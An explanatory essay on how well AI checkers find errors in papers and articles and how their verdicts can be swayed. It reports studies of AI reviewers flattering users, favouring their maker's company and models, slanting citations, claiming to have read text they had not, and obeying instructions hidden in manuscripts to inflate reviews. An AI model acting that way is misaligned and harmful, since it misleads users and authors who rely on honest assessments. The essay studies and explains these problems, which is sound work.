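Suppose a blog post argues that humans are warming the planet because last summer was hot. The checker is right to object that one summer proves nothing, but a reader who concluded that humans aren't warming the planet would be making a worse mistake than the blogger, because plenty of evidence the post doesn't mention supports its conclusion. Boudry and colleagues note that climate denialists accuse scientists of fallacies in this way and treat the label as settling the matter.

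Refuting an argument removes only the support it seemed to give. If a reader thought it 60% likely that phone bans help pupils learn, and the Lindmoor figures raised that to 75%, learning about Eastbeck should bring her back to roughly 60%. To go lower, she would need evidence against phone bans, such as a good trial in which pupils did no better.

A bad argument does count against its conclusion in one situation. If a company has sold a supplement for twenty years, could easily have paid for a trial and still cites only customer testimonials, the lack of better evidence is some evidence that the supplement doesn't work. This is another argument from missing evidence, and it is a good one only if the company would have found and published better evidence if the supplement worked, which an agent can't establish by flagging the testimonials.

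## How many errors in a long text does it find, and which does it miss?

The fallacy tests give a model one short argument at a time. A long text is harder to check because its errors can be anywhere and the checker doesn't know how many there are. Most of the evidence on how many errors AI finds comes from tests on scientific papers, which conferences and authors already use AI to review. The AI conference AAAI-26 added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*).

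### How planted-error tests work

A tester plants errors in a finished paper by changing some passages, and keeps a list of the changes. The checker gets the altered paper without the list. A model usually counts how many of the planted errors the checker's comments identify, because a checker can write dozens of comments on one paper.

The share of errors a checker finds depends on how hard the tester makes them, so a checker with a recall of 70% on one test can have a different recall on another. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but had to rework the first version because the errors were so basic that the models easily found them.

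Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, because models often write the planted ones and may insert the kinds of mistakes that other models tend to detect. Nguyen and colleagues raise this concern about their own test. They also checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors, so even a perfect checker might score well below 100%.

The mix of errors may be unrealistic too. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly over many categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. If the kinds that checkers often miss are more common there than in the test, real recall will be lower than the test result. Testers could instead use real errors from papers that authors have withdrawn or readers have criticised in public, but those are only the errors that somebody noticed.

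### A hundred errors in ten papers

Litvak drew the errors from a list of 62 types, including statistical mistakes, faulty causal claims and conclusions that generalise too far. Some errors were made by changing the text and others by deleting part of it, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. The test included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and two paid review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The last column of the table shows the number of errors caught per comment.

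| System | Run in 2026 | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments | Cost per paper | Errors caught per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 | $0.30 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 | $0.30 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 | $0.13 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 | $0.18 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 | $0.25 | 19 |
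| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 | about $50 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 | $0.32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 | $0.40 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 | $0.03 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 | $0.004 | 18 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 | subscription | 24 |

Differences of a few errors mean little with a sample this small, and all of these models now have successors. Systems that comment more generally catch more errors, but paying more didn't reliably help. Refine.ink cost $8.77 per error caught, compared with about 4 cents for GPT-5.5. It was among the best at finding problems with study design, statistics and internal consistency, but among the worst at finding problems with causal claims and incomplete reporting.

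### How many of the comments are right

GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors. If each catch took one comment, about 14% of its comments identified a planted error. That is a rough lower bound on its precision, because the papers already had flaws before Litvak altered them and nobody checked whether the other 441 comments were right. If half of those were right, its precision would be about 57%.

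Running a checker on an unaltered copy of each paper gives a better idea of how often it raises false flags. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and also ran the checkers on clean copies. A panel of models, helped by software that checked calculations, then judged the flags on the clean copies. On the astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were clearly false, except for two small open models. On the machine-learning papers, the share was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

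These rates probably overstate how good the checkers would seem to a reader. The panel considered only comments that stated a definite problem and put debatable ones in a separate category. A comment could also be correct but too trivial to be worth reading. No human checked the panel's verdicts on false flags.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard. In it, 45 scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human reviewers and three AI agents had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI agents made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct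 ones were more often important.

Most of the incorrect AI criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material across long papers and their supplements, or treating minor issues as serious. The agents could make at most five criticisms per paper, which probably improved their precision by forcing them to choose. By contrast, GPT-5.5 averaged 51 comments per paper in Litvak's test. Kim and colleagues also report that 57.6% of OpenAIReview's comments met their standards, compared with 95.5% for a tool they built themselves, though they have an interest in that comparison.

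King and Worthington compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts. Incorrect claims were about a third as common in the AI reviews. Another model, GPT-5.5, did much of the judging, but former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews when they rated a sample without knowing who had written each one.

Users of the public version of OpenAIReview voted 407 of its comments up and 283 down. They also marked 1,348 comments as resolved, but some evidently did so to get rid of a comment rather than because they had fixed the problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that users resolved 41% of the comments they had voted down and only 24% of those they had voted up.

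### Which kinds of error it catches

GPT-5.5 found some kinds of error much more often than others in the test by Nguyen and colleagues. The table compares a single pass over the paper with OpenAIReview's passage-by-passage method.

| Planted error | Single pass | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Broken reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
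| Small change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

Models miss a flipped minus sign more often than a faulty experiment. A model that only reads an equation may not notice the error, because an incorrect sign looks just as natural as a correct one. To catch it, the model has to redo the calculation, but Nguyen and colleagues ran the models with reasoning turned off.

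Models did better at mathematics in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, who deliberately made a third of the test's errors obvious. The next table shows the results for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions and for Skepthical, a system the researchers built from several models. Skepthical always runs code to check numbers and opens the cited papers.

| Planted error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
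|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused citation | 18.2% | 46.7% | 57.8% | 53.3% |
| Wrong number | 79.5% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Wrong mathematics | 75.6% | 73.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| Other, such as a contradiction | 72.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All | 61.3% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

It matters more that a checker reads the cited sources when they are less well known. Without opening the sources, GPT-5.5 caught over half of the misused citations in machine learning but fewer than one in five in astrophysics, apparently because it knew the machine learning literature better. Opening the cited papers helped Skepthical a lot in astrophysics and not at all in machine learning.

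An agent that can look up sources may not do so. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an agent that could run programs and download papers, using Claude Opus 4.7. When they asked it in one sentence to write a referee report, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any code. It caught 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics and 34.4% in machine learning. With detailed instructions on what to check, it caught 61.0% and 73.3%. This time it wrote programs to test the numbers, but it still didn't download any of the papers cited in the astrophysics texts.

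Detailed instructions don't have to be very long. The full set for a single model was 978 lines long, but GPT-5.5 caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors with a concise version. The choice of model mattered even more than the instructions. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 11.9%.

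Two small models caught less than 3% of the errors in either field, even though their developers had trained them to write reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) introduces a better small model, but it caught only 27% of the errors in a different test, where each of 115 papers contained one altered finding, result or conclusion.

Some weaknesses in a paper are not errors that a tester could plant. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with official human reviews. People wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on whether it offered anything new. An essay can also pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still address a question that doesn't matter.

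### Combining several checkers

Different models miss different errors, so combining them finds more. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 errors, all the models together caught 91, and adding the two paid services raised the total to 93. Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 71.6% for the best model to 83.3% for six models combined. Repeating a check with the same model was less useful. Litvak ran the models three times and found no additional errors, although OpenErrata's developer found new ones by repeating a check.

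The main drawback of pooling is the time it takes the reader. The nine model runs in Litvak's table cost less than $2 per paper in total. But the eleven systems made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, and the reader has to remove the duplicates and decide which of the rest are right.

Pooling would work even better if the systems' misses were independent. An error's chance of escaping all eleven would then be the product of their miss rates:

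0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

Seven of the 100 errors went undetected, more than 400 times the roughly 0.015 that this predicts.

That comparison exaggerates the problem, because several of the systems are versions of the same model and are hardly independent. A fairer calculation uses one model from each company (GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the two paid services. If their misses were independent, the share of errors missed by all five would be 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70 ≈ 0.02, or about two errors. All five actually missed at least seven, the ones that all eleven systems missed, because some errors are hard for every current checker.

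Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers shared 21% of their criticisms, while pairs of human reviewers shared 3%. No human had raised about a quarter of the issues that the AI reviewers found, so pairing an AI with a person works better than pairing two AIs.

Shared errors also weaken the evidence from agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. To work out how many independent votes the panel was worth, he used this formula:

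effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

The task was different and the models are now old, so the figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over directly. But the same reasoning applies to a reader who uses several checkers. A correctly identified error is useful even if only one checker found it. If none of them finds anything, they may all be missing the same errors.

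### Omissions

All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In one paper, for example, the information about preregistration (a public plan written before the data are collected) had been removed, along with the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about both, because without them a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

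Models have trouble with omissions even when they can see what was removed. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues, models were given an original document and an edited copy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at identifying inserted text, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Their scores were an average of 56.9% lower for deleted text. The suggested cause is that attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate one part of a text to another, needs words to act on, and a gap contains none.

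Fox and colleagues tested how well a model finds errors in an AI-written note about a medical consultation by comparing the note with the transcript. They took accurate notes and removed, added or altered a fact, then measured how often the checker scored the faulty note lower than the intact one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Across eight designs, checkers scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was removed. Rewording the request and having the model vote several times didn't solve the problem.

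Changing the task helped the model detect more omissions. In the more sensitive of two methods, the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. It still detected only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty seems to be specific to models.

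The question "Does the paper say how many people dropped out?" gives the model something specific to look for, unlike "Is anything missing?" Someone checking an article usually has no transcript to compare it with, but she can list what that kind of text should contain. For the phone-ban paragraph, the list might include whether the test had changed and how scores had moved in similar towns. Such a list will only reveal omissions that someone could expect. If a journalist interviews five people and leaves out the one who disagreed, no general checklist will reveal what that person said.

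### Newer models and human reviewers

Newer models do very well on some planted errors. A study led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 models on methodological errors in clinical research (reported by Гоменюк, 2026, in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, for the Russian science magazine *N + 1*). Some of the papers came from an earlier experiment with 607 human reviewers, and the rest were randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Human reviewers had found about 27% of the errors. The models found between 53% and 99%. Opus 5.5 found 99%, GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and the very cheap GPT-6 Luna 86%.

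A test from the same month gave much worse results. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four models found 17.0% to 60.5% of the flaws. The gap may be partly due to the models, but the flaws also differed. Hamroun's were specific to each article's field, while Rust's belonged to 14 standard types, such as biased assignment of patients to groups. A model can find many standard flaws by going through a familiar list, so a score of 99% on them doesn't mean it finds 99% of the flaws in any given text.

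Hamroun also had the models review the original articles, all of which journals had already published. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for 100%. Published articles can have serious flaws, but readers can't use a model's verdicts to identify those articles if it recommends major revision or rejection for every article.

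Human reviewers set a low bar for finding planted errors. In an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), only one of 79 human reviews mentioned an inserted flaw. Reviewers usually aim to decide whether a paper deserves publication, not to list every mistake. The result therefore understates what a person could find by looking for errors, though most readers don't look that carefully.

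### Errors in published work

Researchers have also run checkers on published papers without planting errors in them. They can measure precision by verifying what the checkers flag, but they can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many errors the papers contain.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. It flagged an average of 4.7 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers, according to 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*. More than half of the errors were in mathematics or formulas. In most papers, the checker found no error that could affect how readers interpret the results, but it reported at least one in 30.8% of papers from the NeurIPS conference and 23.8% of those from ICLR.

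Mathematics allows a more convincing test, because mathematicians can verify a counterexample (a specific case in which a theorem fails) without trusting the model that found it. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from papers and searched for counterexamples. Among 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, it found a major error, one that required reworking a central claim, in about 6%. It found easily repaired errors in another 30%. In 28%, it found gaps in the literal wording, but the intended meaning was clear. The method can't detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples.

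The rate of major errors fell to 1.5% (two papers) among 137 papers from August and September 2026. Proofs and Prompts suggests that authors had begun to run AI checks and fix the errors before publishing. Another possibility is that more of the newer papers were partly written by AI and that a model has more trouble finding errors in arguments written that way.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five were real, which suggests that AI's precision can be high. One was in a paper he had co-written, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found an error in a proof he had long doubted. But five flags are a small sample, and he couldn't know what the checks had missed in the other papers.

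Some errors are impossible to find by reading, however good the model is. 程 describes an audit in which agents used the code from 2026 ICML conference papers to try to reproduce their results. Among the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced 80% or more of those claims for only 8. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. A failed reproduction doesn't always mean that the paper is wrong, since some code lacked files and some papers relied on models that are no longer available. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a similar exercise in computational physics, where an agent raised substantive concerns about roughly 40% of 111 papers.

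### Essays and news articles

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to essays and news. Scientific papers repeat information, which makes them easier to check. If a tester changes a percentage in the abstract, the correct figure is probably still in a table, so a checker can find the contradiction without outside knowledge. A news article may give the figure only once, so the checker has to look it up. That makes the error more like a misused citation, which the models often missed in astrophysics. Articles about local events are probably harder still, because the model is unlikely to know anything about the events.

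Omissions are also harder to anticipate outside science. A clinical trial should report its sample size, its comparison group and how many patients dropped out, so a checker can look for each one. There is no comparable list of what a personal essay about schools or a magazine profile should include.

On the other hand, most articles are much shorter than papers, so a model has less to keep track of. They also contain few formulas, and OpenAIReview caught small changes to formulas least often. It caught 83.3% of false claims, which is more relevant to articles, but testers choose claims that are definitely false, while essayists more often exaggerate or leave something vague. People can disagree about whether a claim is exaggerated or too vague, which is also likely to reduce precision. That would fit what RoastMyPost's users found, which was that many of its flags on their blog posts were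 wrong.

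## Can the text, the user or the maker sway its verdict?

A checker's verdict should depend only on what a text claims and how well it supports those claims. In tests, the author's style, the user's opinion and the interests of the company that built the model can all change the verdict, though often only slightly.

### Persuasive arguments for false claims

*Truth or Sophistry?* (June 2026) tests whether bad arguments can make a model abandon a correct answer. Its benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 questions with one right answer each, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust (oxygen). If the model answers correctly, the tester gives it a false claim without any argument, such as that the answer is silicon. If the model accepts the claim, the tester discards the question, because the claim alone was enough to mislead it. If the model rejects the claim, the tester gives it up to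 three arguments for the claim, all containing the same type of fallacy, and the model answers the question again after each one.

Resistance = questions with no wrong answer after three arguments / questions where the model knew the answer and didn't accept the bare claim

An answer that expresses uncertainty counts as resisting. These are some of the results, averaged over the benchmark's four sets of questions:

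| Model | Equivocation | Straw man | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 45% | 72% | 83% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 57% | 80% | 93% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 67% | 89% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 85% | 80% | 93% | 89% |

Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better than smaller ones but had the same weak spots. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority, resisting only 39% of them on one set of questions. Asking it to reason step by step on that set improved its resistance to most fallacies by 7% to 13% but slightly reduced its resistance to appeals to authority.

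The fallacies may not be the only reason the models changed their answers. The program that wrote the arguments also received invented facts to use in them, and a model may have accepted those facts as true. All of these models are also old, and the runs with OpenAI's models date from May to July 2025.

A somewhat newer model, GPT-5.1, was also swayed some of the time. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed it and six other models a single argument for a wrong answer to an exam question they had just answered correctly. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4% of its correct answers, and 30.4% when told that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, gave up 17.5%. The models' reasoning modes were switched off, so an assistant that reasons first would probably do better.

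Models are easier to sway when they can't verify the answer themselves. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how well models resist other AI agents that are wrong. Resistance was 74.9% on general exam questions, 41.1% on difficult science questions and 17.8% on obscure facts. Telling a model to stand its ground isn't a good solution, because it also makes the model reject more valid corrections. The paper predicts that retrieval would help, since a search gives the model evidence of its own, but it didn't test this.

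### The same research in different words

An author can influence a checker without using a fallacy or a false fact. For *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with instructions to keep the methods, results and meaning. Each rewrite changed one aspect of the presentation, in one direction or the other. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the originals and the rewrites. The table shows the average change in the overall score.

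| Aspect of the presentation | More of it | Less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confidence about claims and novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

On average, fancier prose barely changed the reviewers' scores, but modest claims lowered them. Emphasising favourable comparisons changed the probability of at least a weak recommendation to accept by an average of 13 percentage points. The effects varied a lot between reviewers, some of which lowered their scores after rewrites meant to help. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered all scores by 1.36 points but didn't make them consistently less sensitive to wording. Some of this sensitivity may be legitimate, since a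 paper that explains its evidence more clearly is a better paper.

A reviewer that doesn't react when the evidence stops supporting the claims is harder to excuse. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, describes an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych with 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 versions, the edit broke a link between evidence and claim that the paper depended on, while the other edits didn't affect the paper's soundness. The automated reviewers' scores for the two groups did not differ significantly. The planted-error tests showed that checkers do find many errors when asked to look for them, so a list of specific faults is probably more informative than an overall score.

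### Texts written for the machine

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions in manuscripts for any AI that might help review them. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts, all on a public preprint site. Some of the instructions only demanded a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. One defence was that the instructions were traps for reviewers who use AI against the rules. The paper rejects this because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests, and a trap would work without requesting a positive review. It also suggests that there were more cases than these 18.

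In 2026, the organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML hid markers in manuscripts to detect AI-written reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers found about 1% of all reviews came from people who had agreed not to use AI but did, and rejected 497 papers as a result. These markers work only because models act on text that their users can't see. In an earlier test that Wang and colleagues cite, one kind of marker left a trace in 98.6% of AI-written reviews.

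A model may be more likely to follow a hidden instruction to add a harmless phrase than one to change its verdict. But in controlled studies, hidden instructions have also raised scores and reduced the number of weaknesses that AI reviewers reported. Wang and colleagues report that some models remain highly vulnerable while others resist much better, and that a reviewer that is robust in one setup can fail in another. So even if a different product with the same model has passed a test, a user can't assume that her own assistant is safe.

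Polishing a text until it scores well with checkers is milder, and conferences allow it. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers using an AI review of each one. A single rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points without improving the science. Repeated rewriting can raise scores further. In one experiment in the survey by Wang and colleagues, rewriting guided by AI feedback raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, and some criticisms of unchanged weaknesses softened or disappeared. But the gains aren't dependable, and Li and colleagues found that they diminished after the second rewrite.

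Using a checker before publication is often good practice. Wang and colleagues distinguish revisions that improve the work or make it easier to assess from revisions that only change how the evaluator responds. An author who corrects a miscalculated percentage is improving the work.

Even an author's honest use of a checker makes a reader's later check less informative. Suppose an article has 10 errors, the author's checker finds 7 and she corrects them. A reader who runs the same checker may see no flags, although 3 errors remain. Before the corrections, the reader would have seen 7 flags and known to be careful. A checker built on a different model has a better chance of finding the other 3.

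### How a flip test works

Forethought's flip test changes one detail and compares the verdicts, which can reveal bias based on who wrote the text, which side it takes or who is asking.

A reader could try it on the phone-ban paragraph by asking a checker to rate from 1 to 10 how well the evidence supports the conclusion. The same request can produce different ratings, so she asks ten times for each version, always in a new conversation. Suppose these are the results:

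| What she adds to the request | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 |
| "I wrote this." | 5.3 |
| "I think this is wrong." | 3.1 |

If the ratings for each version have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(1²/10 + 1²/10) ≈ 0.45. Claiming authorship raised the rating by 1.9, more than four times the standard error, so the increase is probably not due to chance. The drop of 0.3 when she disagreed with the text could easily be chance.

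To swap the side the paragraph argues for, she can rewrite it to say that Lindmoor allowed phones, scores rose by 8% and every country should allow them too. The evidence is as weak as before, so the agent should give about the same rating and raise matching flags.

A difference in verdicts isn't always bias. A checker may draw on other research on phones in schools that makes one conclusion more plausible, so the reader should ask only about the evidence in the text. The author's expertise can be relevant too. A checker can also pass the test by being equally bad both times, for example by praising every text.

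### What the user reveals

Models flatter users most when a question has no definite answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models praised users' answers more than the answers deserved. In moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. On questions with a definite answer, Sonnet's rate was only 1.3% in economics and 0.3% in chemistry. The moral reasoning figures are less certain, because it is harder to judge how much praise a moral argument deserves. But asking for feedback on an essay is much like asking for feedback on a moral argument. The models mostly praised the answer ("strong", "nuanced") rather than the person, which makes the praise look like an assessment.

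A checker can flatter an author without having read the text. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) recounts how a writer, Guinzburg, gave ChatGPT links to several articles and asked for an opinion. ChatGPT praised particular lines that Guinzburg had never written.

A user can also sway a verdict by objecting to it. *SycoBench-600* (2026) tested how seven assistants responded when users expressed doubt, claimed authority or suggested a wrong answer. The assistants' resistance to this pressure varied widely, and those willing to change an answer weren't necessarily good at telling right corrections from wrong ones. An author who argues until the checker withdraws a flag has therefore learned little about whether the flag was right.

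A user's opinion can sway an assistant even if the user never states it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that models echo a user's viewpoint more only when they can infer it accurately from earlier conversations. However, personalization doesn't always make a model less independent. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that its effect on their independence depended on their role.

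The named author of a text can also affect a model's verdict. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale had four models make 192,000 assessments of statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely when they didn't know the source, but no longer did when told that the same statements came from another model or a person of a given nationality. Earlier work cited in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that models rated texts highest when the label named an expert, followed by a human, an AI and an unknown author.

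### What the maker builds in

Sycophancy comes partly from training. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. In the explanation that Willison (2025) quotes, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Models can also favour the company that made them. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran flip tests in which only the company names changed. In one, the user was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic in a second test, where the company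 was only tagged in a tweet and the question was about the whole industry. The second test matters because, in the first, a model could reasonably have taken the question to be about the company named.

Another of their tests resembles a reading task. A user with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked for research on whether interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to taking the offer when Anthropic had made it. Every citation was relevant, so a user who saw one answer couldn't have detected the slant. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic. Betley and colleagues developed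 most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes those models look worse than the others.

An agent can favour an answer because it is labelled as the work of its own maker's model. In the same study, coding agents chose the best of four answers, all written by one model but randomly labelled as coming from different ones. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's agent chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, when chance would give 25%. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on general questions but not on proofs. Telling the agents to use only the information needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Deleting the author's name from a text is therefore safer than asking the agent to ignore it.

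The makers may not have intended any of this. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred a fictitious company after being told they came from it. The evidence on whether models prefer AI-written texts is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that AI judges share a preference for such texts, with no detectable extra preference for their own. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI markers gave AI-written essays lower marks than human-written ones, although human markers rated the two about equally.

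### Political and commercial slant

A politically slanted model may criticise one side more willingly than the other. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to write about paired topics such as socialism and capitalism. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of the religion's doctrines, institutions and history. When asked to criticise Islam, it refused to write a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticism of particular laws and movements. On a scale where 100% means that a model's tone and framing were balanced in every pair, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%. These percentages are rough, because GPT-5.5 did the scoring and no two topics are perfectly equivalent. Phan and colleagues raised a small model's score from 20.9% to 61.5% with about 1,000 training prompts,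 which suggests that makers could reduce the slant.

A model can also be slanted in which arguments it includes. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models neutral questions about 28 controversial topics and compared the answers with a roughly balanced list of arguments. All eight favored socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, both in which ones they included and in how much space they gave them. No model covered more than 58.4% of the listed arguments, even when given 1,000 words.

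That isn't necessarily a fault, because giving each side the same number of arguments doesn't make those arguments equally good. Several of the models were also old, and neither study asked for a verdict on a text. But a checker that lists the strongest objections to an article makes the same kind of selection, and the reader doesn't see the objections it left out. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also found that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the question.

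There is less evidence about commercial slant in checking. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that recommended sponsored products, and found that a short request from the user stopped this in all of them, except when the products were harmful. A checker's maker could have a similar interest in how the checker treats an article about an advertiser, but recommending a product is a different task from judging a text.

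### Human critics are biased too

People are swayed in many of the same ways. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, emotional wording made people worse at naming fallacies. A friend who knows you wrote the essay will probably be kind about it, and a newspaper's reviewer may go easy on its owner. Human judgement is also noisy. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which showed that whether a paper was accepted depended heavily on which reviewers it got.

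A checker is easier to test repeatedly on identical texts than a human critic, who would recognise the phone-ban paragraph on a second reading even with a different author's name. A checker won't recognise it in a new conversation if its memory of earlier conversations is off. The twenty extra requests in the example would cost very little, and the reader would learn how much claiming authorship changes this checker's verdict on this kind of text. A bias in a popular checker also affects many more readers than one biased critic could.

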